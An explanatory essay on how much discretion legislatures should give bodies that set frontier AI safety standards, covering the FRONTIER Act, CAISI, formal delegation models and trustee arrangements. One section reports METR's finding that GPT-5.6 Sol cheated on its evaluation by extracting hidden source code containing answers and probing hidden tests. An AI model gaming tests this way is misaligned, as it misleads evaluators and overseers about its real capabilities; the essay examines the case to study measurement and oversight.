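# How much rule-making power to give the bodies that set safety standards for frontier AI

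## What is handed over when a body sets AI safety standards

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws often identify them by the computing power used to train them. Governments want the companies that build them to limit a few severe risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. A legislature can state that aim easily, but the details are harder to set in law because they are technical, they change within months, and a handful of companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Legislatures therefore tend to state a general duty and leave other bodies to work out what it requires.

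A safety standard is a stated requirement, threshold or test method used to judge a developer's model or practices. A standards body is any public or private organization that writes such standards or decides how to measure them. An evaluation body tests models or examines developers' safety practices, and often chooses the method too. Delegation is when one body gives another decision-making power that the grantor can limit or withdraw. Discretion is the range of decisions the recipient can then make without further permission. Economists and political scientists call the grantor the principal and the recipient the agent.

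The agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes both problems in American administrative law, which governs expert agencies. Congress often creates an agency because it cannot follow a field itself, so it also struggles to judge the agency's work. The agency may also drift from its public purpose through internal pressure or through capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of those it regulates. Caputo writes mainly about delegating governance work to AI systems, but these problems apply equally to a standards body with a human staff.

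Anyone designing a grant of rule-making power must decide how much discretion the body gets, which controls apply, and what kind of relationship it will have with the legislature. The legislature can choose a body for its judgement and then largely leave it alone, or it can hold the body to account for each decision through instructions, monitoring, review and sanctions. Sensible choices depend on what the body receives, which is easiest to see by following a single duty down the chain of delegation.

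### One duty, from legislature to developer

If a legislature enacts a duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, somebody still has to decide which models the duty covers, which dangers count, how much risk is too much, how to test for it, what result passes and what happens after a failure.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, shows one way to distribute these decisions. By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted it among three serious federal bills on frontier AI. Its sponsors have revised it since July, but the details below come from the July version and summaries of it.

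Congress itself would decide which companies are covered and which dangers count. The heavier duties would fall on companies above set levels of revenue and AI spending. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, lists the revenue thresholds as $50 million for large developers and $5 billion for very large ones. According to the same summary, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. BillTrack50, another tracker, says the dangers include cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control. Setting even these numbers involves policy choices. For example, a company with little revenue would escape the heavier duties even if its model were dangerous.

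Defining catastrophe leaves open how likely one may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" a defined term, so whoever defines it holds much of the bill's power. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, that would be CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards centre. CAISI would work with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, and companies would have no say in the definition.

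Australia's government has so far left more undecided than the American sponsors did. In November 2026 it announced mandatory protections for frontier AI, including security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports, with a new regulator to enforce them. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the definitions, thresholds and penalties still await consultation and drafting.

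In the United States, a federal agency would decide who is fit to judge developers' risk controls. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an Under Secretary would license and oversee independent verification organizations, private bodies that judge whether those controls are adequate. PolicyRisk also describes an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which would leave the Secretary to decide what counts as imminent.

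Somebody then has to turn "acceptable" into things an evaluator can measure, and private firms already do some of this. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, wrote a benchmark called DualChem under a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that the best answered roughly 67% correctly, and that models mostly answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dual-use. Someone still has to decide whether 67% is a dangerous score, and the choice of questions has already influenced that decision.

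Under the bill, the verifier would decide what passes, assessing on a continuing basis whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations reach the acceptable level. But the developer writes the framework first, and OpenAI's practice shows how much judgement developers exercise. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI applied its own risk categories to its new models, treated the models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, describes a wider pattern in which providers, more than regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems.

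The consequences of failing a test depend on the bill. Under FRONTIER, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but an enforcement official would first have to decide that the shortfall amounts to a violation. Hashim and colleagues report that the rival MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A developer that failed under that bill could not release the model. The person who designs a test may therefore not know whether failing it will lead to a negotiation, a lawsuit or a ban.

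### Technical choices that carry policy

An evaluation from June 2026 shows why this chain can't be divided into political decisions at the top and technical ones below.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR reports results as a 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the time a human would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time, not how long the agent itself runs. Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

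METR (2026) worked out the horizon under three scoring conventions:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* illustrates the gap between them by noting that the low figure puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

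No law depended on this number. But if a statute had barred the release of any model with a horizon above 50 hours, the scoring convention would have decided the outcome, since Sol would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under either alternative. No scoring convention is neutral. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure honest work, but it also makes a model that cheats look weaker, and so safer, which is an odd result for a regulator worried about loss of control. Counting cheating as success may credit the model with skill it lacks, since finding an answer key is a different ability from solving the problem. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the drafting of the task matters too.

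METR still concluded that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That may well have been right, but it was a judgement on mixed evidence, and a standard with a numerical limit would have had no obvious place for it. Such a standard needs a rule for results that nobody can interpret. The rule would determine whether the uncertainty falls on the public, by counting an inconclusive test as a pass, or on the developer, by counting it as a failure. This is a policy choice, although it could easily end up in a technical annex.

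Sol may be an extreme case, but the general difficulty is common. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. Caputo would allow the research behind a risk threshold to be delegated under clear guidance, as long as an accountable human could still accept or reject the result. The METR case suggests that this person needs to see the scoring conventions as well as the final figure.

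### Rules, principles and the act of testing

How much discretion a legislature grants depends heavily on how it words the grant. A detailed rule settles in advance what is required, for example by barring a model's release until it scores below a stated figure on a named test. A broad principle, such as a duty to keep risk acceptable, sets the aim and leaves whoever applies it to decide what meets that aim.

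FRONTIER favours broad principles over detailed rules, and its supporters regard that as its main strength. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices will change. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that perfect but fixed rules will not work, and likes that competing verifiers could improve their methods under one public standard. The METR episode partly supports them, since a statute based on time horizons would already be in difficulty. But a principle leaves the hard decisions to the verifier, whom voters cannot remove and whose reasoning they may never read. A detailed rule keeps those decisions with the legislature, but may soon be out of date.

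Standards vary in how much they leave to the developer. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) distinguishes standards for terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces. A process standard might require a developer to keep an incident response plan but leave most of the plan's content to the developer. A performance standard sets a result the product must reach. Most standards are voluntary when published, but they can become binding, even years later, if lawmakers refer to them in regulation.

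In principle, the writer of a standard decides what a product must achieve, and the tester reports whether it did. Where measurement is mature, the tester has little discretion, so two competent laboratories that crash-test the same car model should get nearly the same readings. Frontier AI has few tests like this. An evaluator who must decide what to do about cheating, or which chemistry questions indicate real danger, is completing the standard during the test. A legislature that grants only the power to test may therefore hand over more power than it intended.

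### Formal and real authority

A body with the legal right to decide may lack the knowledge to use that right. The standard account of this problem is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 article by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

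In their model a principal and an agent each work to find out which of several projects is worth choosing. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her best project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal follows the agent's recommendation, provided their interests are close enough, and receives on average only a share *α* of that value, because the agent recommends what suits him. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. Before the cost of her own effort, the principal can expect

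*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

The second term covers the cases where she signs the decision but the agent has in effect made it. She can reduce those cases by investigating more herself, which raises *E*. The agent then expects his own work to count less often, so he puts in less effort and *e* falls. Close supervision has this drawback even when it takes her little work, and the best amount depends on how far the two sides' interests agree.

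The same mechanism appears in frontier AI, though the chain has more than two parties. METR chose its own method and wrote its own conclusions about Sol. OpenAI supplied the access, the additional benchmark scores and the reports of internal incidents, and it had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions or tone, and it supports this kind of arrangement as a prototype. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the model's terms, an evaluator that sees only what the developer provides has a low *E*, however good its staff.

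Government testers face a similar problem. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of May 2026, reported more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and often with safeguards reduced or removed. This access is considerable, but it depends on agreements with the developers. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the centre's funding at $10 million a year in November, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent head and no longer published its research.

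### Who does what in December 2026

CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because an executive order of September 2026 required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The older abbreviation is still more familiar.

| Body | Main work | Legal power |
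|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Tests models, writes guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards | Cannot compel access; works through voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and conducts safety research for the British government | No statutory power to compel access; relies on developers' cooperation |
| EU AI Office (part of the European Commission) | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Through the Commission, can demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines |
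| CEN-CENELEC (European standards organizations) | Write technical standards, some at the Commission's request | No enforcement power; a harmonised standard gives a legal presumption of compliance once officially cited |
| Frontier Model Forum (industry body) | Develops and shares safety practices among developers | None |
| Private evaluators, such as METR | Test models or review safety practices | None of their own; access depends on the developer |

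The entry for CAISI follows the mandate published in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, now plan a separate standards authority without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Only the EU AI Office has the formal power to make a developer cooperate. The position in the United States is less clear than the table suggests, because the White House has become involved without a statute. In August it announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October the administration was planning to move three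 senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing scheme as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already need a kind of permission that no statute requires, under criteria that outsiders cannot check.

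Private evaluators may soon have more work on similar terms. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to outside audits, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the fact that each company can pick its own auditor, who needs no government licence. This also gives the audited company discretion over who decides whether its controls are good enough.

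## How much discretion to grant

A legislature can write every detail of the standards itself, give a standards body full discretion, or let the body decide within limits. In 1977, the economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard way of comparing these options. Later work has refined it but kept the basic trade-off, which is that discretion lets the body use its knowledge but also lets it pursue its own aims.

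### The delegation model

Suppose a legislature wants developers to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above some cut-off on a test of cyberattack skills. It believes the right cut-off lies between 60 and 72 points, with every value in that range equally likely. A standards body can find the right value through research, but it prefers a slightly more permissive cut-off than the legislature does, perhaps because it depends on the industry for money or staff.

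Let *W* be the width of the range, here 12 points. Let *b* be the body's bias, the number of points by which its preferred cut-off exceeds the right one. The legislature's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 4 points is four times as bad as an error of 2. The legislature can't pay the body to choose the right cut-off and can only limit which cut-offs the body may choose.

If the legislature writes a fixed rule, its best choice is the midpoint, 66. The error is then anywhere from zero to half the range, in either direction, and the average squared error is

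*W²/12*

If it grants full discretion, the body finds the right value and adds its bias every time. The loss is always

*b²*

The legislature can also set a ceiling and let the body choose freely below it. Ball and Gao (2023) show in *Benefiting from Bias* that the best ceiling is the cut-off the legislature would choose if it knew only that the ceiling was binding. In this example, that ceiling is *b* points below the top of the range. The ceiling binds whenever the right value lies in the top *2b* points, and the average of those values equals the ceiling.

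The expected loss has two parts. When the ceiling doesn't bind, the body errs by *b* as before. When it does bind, the error runs evenly from *b* points too permissive to *b* points too strict, which gives an average squared error of *b²/3*. The ceiling binds in a share *2b/W* of cases, so the total is

*b²(1 − 2b/W) + (b²/3)(2b/W) = b² − 4b³/(3W)*

This formula holds for a bias of up to half the range. At that point the ceiling is at the midpoint and the body always wants to exceed it, so the ceiling acts as a fixed rule.

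| Range *W* | Bias *b* | Fixed rule | Full discretion | Best ceiling | How often the ceiling binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 3.11 | 33% |
| 12 | 5 | 12 | 25 | 11.11 | 83% |
| 24 | 5 | 48 | 25 | 18.06 | 42% |

Full discretion beats a fixed rule whenever the body's bias is less than about 29% of the range. With a bias of 2, even full discretion causes only a third of the fixed rule's loss, because the body's knowledge reduces the loss by much more than its bias adds. With a bias of 5 on the same range, full discretion causes about twice the fixed rule's loss. Doubling the range makes full discretion better again, because a legislature that knows so little does better to trust a badly biased expert than to guess.

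The middle row is the most useful for AI policy. A body with a bias of 5 would be dangerous without limits, but under a ceiling it does slightly better than the legislature could alone. The gain is small because the ceiling binds five times out of six, and the body's knowledge matters only in the remaining cases. Evidence that a standards body favours the industry is therefore a reason to limit its discretion, but not always to exclude it.

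One of these results, which political scientists call the ally principle, is that a legislature should give more freedom to a body whose aims are closer to its own. The model is symmetrical, so it also applies to a body staffed by people who fear AI more than the legislature does. Such a body would set the cut-off too low, and the legislature would correct this by setting a floor.

Ceilings are common in practice. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and tariff limits. But a ceiling isn't always the best limit. In Jia's counterexample, the right value on a hundred-point scale is equally likely to be 40 or 90, and the body always wants 10 points more. If the legislature allows only 40 and 90, the body picks the right value each time, which no ceiling can achieve. Even when the right value is 40 and the body wants 50, it picks 40 because 90 is further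 away. A short menu of permitted levels can therefore work better than a ceiling when the possible answers fall into a few distinct groups.

The case for a ceiling is strongest when the legislature and the standards body roughly agree. In *Optimal Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found that a legislature should allow an unbroken range of choices when the agent's preferences are close enough to its own. Their earlier article on repeated dealings, *Relational Delegation* (2007), found that delegation up to a threshold is best when the agent's bias is small, under almost any distribution of the right answer.

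### When the bias is unknown

The calculation requires a value for *b*, and no legislature has one for an AI standards body. A legislature can look at who funds the body and where its staff go to work next, but neither gives a value for *b* in points on a test.

In the example with the 12-point range, underestimating the body's bias does more harm than overestimating it. A legislature that believes the bias is 2 will set the ceiling at 70. If the bias is really 5, its expected loss is 14.11, which is worse than under a fixed rule. A legislature that believes the bias is 5 will set the ceiling at 67. If the bias is really 2, its expected loss is 5.36, which is more than the 3.11 it could have achieved but less than half the loss under a fixed rule. So a legislature that is unsure of the bias should set the ceiling low, at least in this example.

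A more cautious approach is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss instead of the smallest average loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, do this for a legislature that has no idea which answers are more likely. With a range of 12 and a bias of 5, the worst-case loss under a fixed rule is 36, when the right value lies at one end of the range. Under full discretion, it is 25, and He and colleagues show that no single set of permitted choices can do better. A ceiling of 67 also gives a worst-case loss of 25, so the legislature can add it without making the worst case worse.

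The paper then shows that a legislature could improve on this by randomizing. The paper's best rule always allows a strict default, always forbids a band just above it, and allows a range of more permissive choices whose limits are drawn by lot. In the example, this rule would cut the worst loss from 25 to about 19. It stays optimal when the legislature knows only the largest bias the body might have.

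Nobody is likely to set AI safety limits by lottery, and Jia concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. The forbidden band, which stops a body from relaxing a standard in small steps, is more practical. The body must either keep the strict default or make a case for relaxing it by some minimum amount, and a biased body will make that larger change only when the facts favour it. The proof covers the band and the lottery together, though, so it doesn't establish that the band would help by itself.

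A ceiling set by the legislature also has to constrain the standards body in practice. Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* studies a bureaucrat who can exceed the legislature's limits, though doing so has some downside for him. A standards body may be able to get around a limit without breaking the rules. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the scoring convention can decide whether a model stays under a numerical limit, so a cap would restrict very little if the statute let the body choose how to score models. The legislature would have to limit the choice of scoring method as well as the number.

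### Getting the body to learn

In the basic model, the standards body already knows the right answer, but a real body has to find it. That takes years of work, and someone needs an incentive to do it.

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this problem with two kinds of official. Zealots care about policy, while slackers care only about pay and conditions. Officials decide whether to put effort into becoming experts and whether to stay in government, and the legislature decides how much discretion to give them.

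In Gailmard and Patty's model, much of the expertise officials acquire is valuable only inside the job. The legislature may later dismiss them or use their work for policies they dislike. Job security reduces that risk but doesn't reward expertise. Discretion does, because it lets experts bend policy towards their own views. Only officials who care strongly about policy, called "zealots" in the model, value this reward, so only they become experts. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can't get "neutral competence", meaning experts with no agenda of their own. It must choose between experts with strong views and real influence and officials who never learn the subject and soon leave.

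As in Aghion and Tirole's model, tighter control can stop the standards body from learning, and the legislature then loses the knowledge that made delegation worthwhile. The legislature also has to keep its promise of discretion, because officials who expect to lose that discretion later won't invest in expertise now.

The argument applies only partly to frontier AI. Gailmard and Patty limit it to skills that lose value outside the job, because the wider labour market already rewards skills that people can take elsewhere. Skill in testing AI models transfers easily, and developers pay well for it. If a government evaluation body can't keep people with that skill, the problem is probably pay more than discretion. Knowledge of classified threats, or of how a regulator handled past cases, fits the theory much better.

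The ally principle also has exceptions when expertise is costly to acquire. Ball and Gao find that, under certain conditions on the cost of research, a legislature does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. The legislature can motivate research by forbidding the choice that an uninformed agent would fall back on, because the agent must then investigate or accept something it dislikes. This ban harms the legislature less when its own fallback differs from the agent's. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) has a related result: an agent who starts out less certain than the principal will consider a wider range of options worth investigating. These results are narrow and concern modest differences, so they don't support handing safety standards to a body with a strong interest in weak ones. They do suggest that a legislature shouldn't fill a standards body only with people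 who already share its opinions.

### Acceptable risk is partly a question of values

The right cut-off for frontier AI is only partly a matter of fact, though the model treats it as entirely factual. It depends on how much a given test score raises the chance of a serious cyberattack, which is a hard factual question. But it also depends on how much extra risk the public should bear in exchange for a more useful model, and research can't settle that because it is a question of values.

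A standard-setting body's greater knowledge is a reason to defer to it when it disagrees with the legislature about facts, but not when they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because an expert in cyberattacks has no special authority on what the public should tolerate. The legislature may also have no settled view on acceptable risk, in which case the body's view can't be biased relative to the legislature's.

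Caputo suggests that setting critical risk thresholds may be among the decisions governments shouldn't delegate, because of its significance for human life. He writes mainly about AI systems, but his reasoning also applies in part to a standards body made up of people whom voters can't remove.

The legislature could set the tolerable risk and leave the body to translate it into tests. A statute might say that a model must not add more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 50 people, and the body would then decide which test score corresponds to that chance. Safety regulators in some older industries use such figures. In AI, the translation may be too uncertain for the figure to constrain anyone, since evaluators could disagree in good faith about the probability by a factor of a hundred. Even so, with a stated figure, the body would have to explain how its cut-off relates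 to a decision that elected people made. Without one, the body itself decides how much risk is tolerable each time it picks a cut-off.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Squared error treats a cut-off that is 3 points too strict the same as one that is 3 points too permissive, but for frontier AI the consequences are very different. If the cut-off is too strict, a developer adds safeguards it didn't need, and the body can relax the standard the next year. If it is too permissive, the result could be a catastrophe that revising the standard later can't undo.

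Suppose the legislature in the model instead counts a permissive error as nine times as bad as a strict error of the same size. With a range of 12 and a bias of 2, the best ceiling drops from 70 to 66, and the best fixed rule drops from 66 to 63. The losses are now 20 for the ceiling, 27 for the fixed rule and 36 for full discretion. Full discretion is clearly worse than a fixed rule for this body, although it was much better when errors counted equally.

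If permissive errors count *k* times as much, the best ceiling lies *b√k* below the top of the range. When *k* is 25, the best ceiling for this mildly biased body is so low that it always binds. Discretion then has no value, so the legislature should fix the cut-off at 62.

The case for strict rules in the statute depends on the legislature being right about the range. Suppose new research shows that the correct cut-off is 50, well below anything the legislature considered. A fixed rule of 62 would then be 12 points too permissive until the legislature changed the law. A body with a bias of 2 and the freedom to go lower would choose 52. If permissive errors are the main concern, the legislature could therefore set a strict ceiling and let the body choose a lower cut-off. This has an advantage over a fixed number because the body can still tighten the standard in response to bad news.

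Weighting the errors still understates the problem. An average is a sensible guide when a legislature will make many such decisions and can recover from the bad ones. If one bad decision could do permanent damage on a large scale, the average is less relevant, and the worst-case method of He and colleagues fits better. But a legislature that looks only at the worst case will accept large, certain losses to avoid very unlikely ones.

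### When legislatures actually delegate

Political scientists have tested whether real legislatures behave as the model predicts. The best-known test, *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999), compares Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Congress can write the details in committee, which takes time and invites favours for special interests, or leave them to an agency, which may have different goals.

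One study examined 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. It measured the share of each law's major provisions that gave the executive branch discretion, then reduced that share in proportion to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, reporting duties, public hearings and appeals. A law that delegated in 40% of its provisions and contained half of the constraints would therefore lose half of its 40% and score 20%.

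The average discretion score was 18%. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and only nine scored above 50%. Congress kept the details of taxes, social security and the minimum wage for itself and gave the most freedom in defence, health research and environmental policy. Discretion was about 4 percentage points lower when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, as the ally principle predicts. It was higher in complex policy areas. Epstein and O'Halloran measured complexity by how many hearings the responsible committees held. Discretion was also higher when the committee in charge had views unusual for its party. Their book *Delegating Powers* derives the same three predictions from a formal model.

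Average discretion fell over the period, as the share of delegating provisions stayed roughly constant and the constraints attached to them grew. This is evidence against the common complaint that Congress simply hands its power away.

The index gives every major provision the same weight, so a law could score low while delegating its most important decision. The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk mitigation, for example, would count as a single provision. Lavertu (2013), who used the same data, calls the measure imperfect but says it covers different issues far better than any other measure available for Congress.

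State legislatures offer a better test of other influences because their institutions vary. Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, compared laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 48 American states in 1995 and 1996. They counted the new words each state enacted, on the theory that longer laws leave agencies less freedom. The totals ranged from 216 words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California. Alaska's law on managed care, for example, used about 600 words to tell an agency to design some pilot projects, while Massachusetts's used more than 3,000 and specified who should enrol, how to notify them and where to put the clinics.

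Legislatures wrote more detail when both chambers opposed the governor's party. They wrote less when they had other means of control, such as the power to veto an agency's rules. Legislatures with higher pay, which Huber and colleagues used as a measure of professionalism, also wrote more. A part-time legislature may distrust an agency and still give it wide discretion because the legislators lack the time and knowledge to write a more detailed law. This could easily happen with AI laws in smaller states.

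Word counts are a rough guide to discretion, since a long law may just cover more ground. Huber and colleagues tried to correct for this by accounting for each state's Medicaid spending. Huber and Shipan's later book, *Deliberate Discretion?*, includes a detailed study of Michigan, but they don't treat it as a test of their theory because the relevant institutions didn't change there. Frontier AI law has the same problem for now, with only a few recent cases and no long record to compare them with.

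Research suggests that political conflict also affects who receives the power. In Postell's (2023) summary, the theory predicts broad grants of power to politically accountable officials when one party controls the government, and narrow grants to officials shielded from the president when control is divided. Farhang (2021) finds that Congress has responded to polarization by limiting bureaucratic and presidential power more often, and by writing more detailed regulatory laws when it relies on courts to enforce them.

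All this research explains what legislators do to win elections, but it doesn't show that the resulting policies were good. Epstein and O'Halloran give airline safety as an example of an issue politicians are happy to delegate, because it is highly technical and voters blame them for crashes but don't thank them for safe flights. Frontier AI has the same features, so legislators may delegate it widely whether or not they should. But Epstein and O'Halloran also note that airline safety failures are easy to detect, which makes the agency easy to monitor, whereas a weak AI safety standard might look adequate for years.

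### Principles first, detailed rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal on how specific frontier AI law should be. It recommends that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow broad principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers interpret them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. It says the law should then probably become more detailed over time, though some requirements could be detailed rules from the start.

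Detailed rules make clear to developers what they must do and are cheaper to enforce, but they may go out of date, and they encourage companies to treat compliance as box-ticking. Principles suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve its aim.

The model also supports reducing discretion over time if research narrows the range of plausible answers while the bias stays at 5. At a range of 24, a ceiling with discretion below it reduces the loss from 48 to about 18. At a range of 12 it reduces the loss by less than one point, and at 10 it doesn't reduce it at all. So once a legislature knows roughly what the right standard is, it should write that standard into law. It may never know this if AI capabilities change faster than research can narrow the range.

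Schuett and colleagues accept that a more detailed approach might be better if the assumptions behind their advice are wrong. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, and that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules.

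Several of these assumptions still look right in 2026. The dispute over how to score Sol's cheating shows that measurement remains immature, and a detailed rule written two years earlier would probably not have covered the problem. The last assumption is reasonable for the largest companies but weaker for smaller ones. A company just above the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold of $50 million may not be able to afford a long argument with a regulator about what a principle means.

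The most serious difficulty comes from combining the assumptions. Under a system of principles, the developer interprets the duty first, and Schuett and colleagues agree that its interests differ from the public's. In the model's terms, the law gives discretion to the party with the largest bias, and oversight has to act as the ceiling on that discretion. If oversight is weak, developers have nearly full discretion. Principles without a capable regulator are therefore a different policy from the one Schuett and colleagues propose, even though the statute might read the same. CAISI's small budget and reliance on voluntary access suggest that the United States is much closer to the weaker version.

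Judging a company's practices is also probably not much easier than writing rules. A regulator can often see that a safety plan is careless without being able to write a better one. But to decide whether a careful plan is good enough, it needs a standard to judge the plan against, and that standard is most of what a rule would contain.

Epstein and O'Halloran describe more basic objections from two of the best-known critics of broad delegation, neither of whom was writing about AI. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argues that Congress could find time to write detailed laws if it wanted to, and that delegation lets legislators avoid stating what a policy will cost and whom it will benefit. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued that open-ended mandates leave agencies responding to whichever organized groups press them hardest. For frontier AI, those groups would include a few very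 rich companies that also hold most of the information.

Companies can also bias detailed statutes in their own favor. Epstein and O'Halloran cite the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which was full of numerical detail. Congress had largely left the numbers to the industries concerned, which chose ones that benefited them. If legislators wrote detailed AI rules today, they would probably have to get many of the numbers from developers, and the resulting bias would be fixed in law.

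Schuett and colleagues stress that the right level of detail varies by requirement, which is probably the most practical part of their proposal. A legislature can already write detailed rules on how soon a developer must report a serious incident or how long it must keep test records, because the range of sensible answers is narrow. It can also state the level of risk it will tolerate, because that is its own decision. The range is still wide for how to choose tests and score results, so discretion under a strict ceiling is better there. A statute can also let officials adjust particular numbers later, as the FRONTIER Act would with its thresholds.

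## Delegation based on trust

In the delegation model, a legislature controls a biased standards body by limiting what it can choose. A legislature can instead put most of its effort into choosing the right body and then leave it alone. Political scientists call a body in this position a trustee, a term from private law. The founder of a trust hands over property to a trustee, who manages it for the benefit of others. The founder can write a purpose into the trust deed but normally can't tell the trustee how to manage the property afterwards.

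To set up a trustee for AI safety standards, a legislature would look for people whose aims and competence it could check from their careers. It would give them a written purpose, such as keeping the risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe below a stated level, along with a guaranteed budget and terms long enough to outlast the government that appointed them. It would allow their removal only for misconduct or incapacity. Neither the legislature nor the president could then tell them which cut-off to set or which model to approve. The legislature could still change the purpose by passing a new law, or choose different people when the terms ended.

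An ordinary agent may have just as much day-to-day freedom, but it knows that it could receive an instruction at any time and will probably avoid decisions that would provoke one.

### Why a government would give up the power to intervene

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the best-known argument for trustees in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), which separates two reasons for delegating. A legislature may want to save time and use expert knowledge, in which case it should pick an agent who shares its aims and keep the right to give instructions. Or it may want people to believe its promises about future policy. An agent who must obey the legislature can't help with that, because the agent's promises are no more credible than the legislature's own.

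Political promises are hard to believe partly because the next legislature can repeal them. The government that made a promise may also have good reasons to break it later, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Suppose a government announces that it will block any frontier model without strong safeguards, which cost $20 million. A developer skips them and finishes a model that would bring the country $500 million in benefits and $300 million in expected harm. The government can now gain $200 million by waiving its rule. A developer that foresees the waiver won't pay for safeguards. If the decision instead belongs to a body that enforces the standard and takes no outside instructions, the developer expects a model without safeguards to be blocked, so it pays the $20 million. The country then gets the benefits with much less harm, and the body may never need to block a release.

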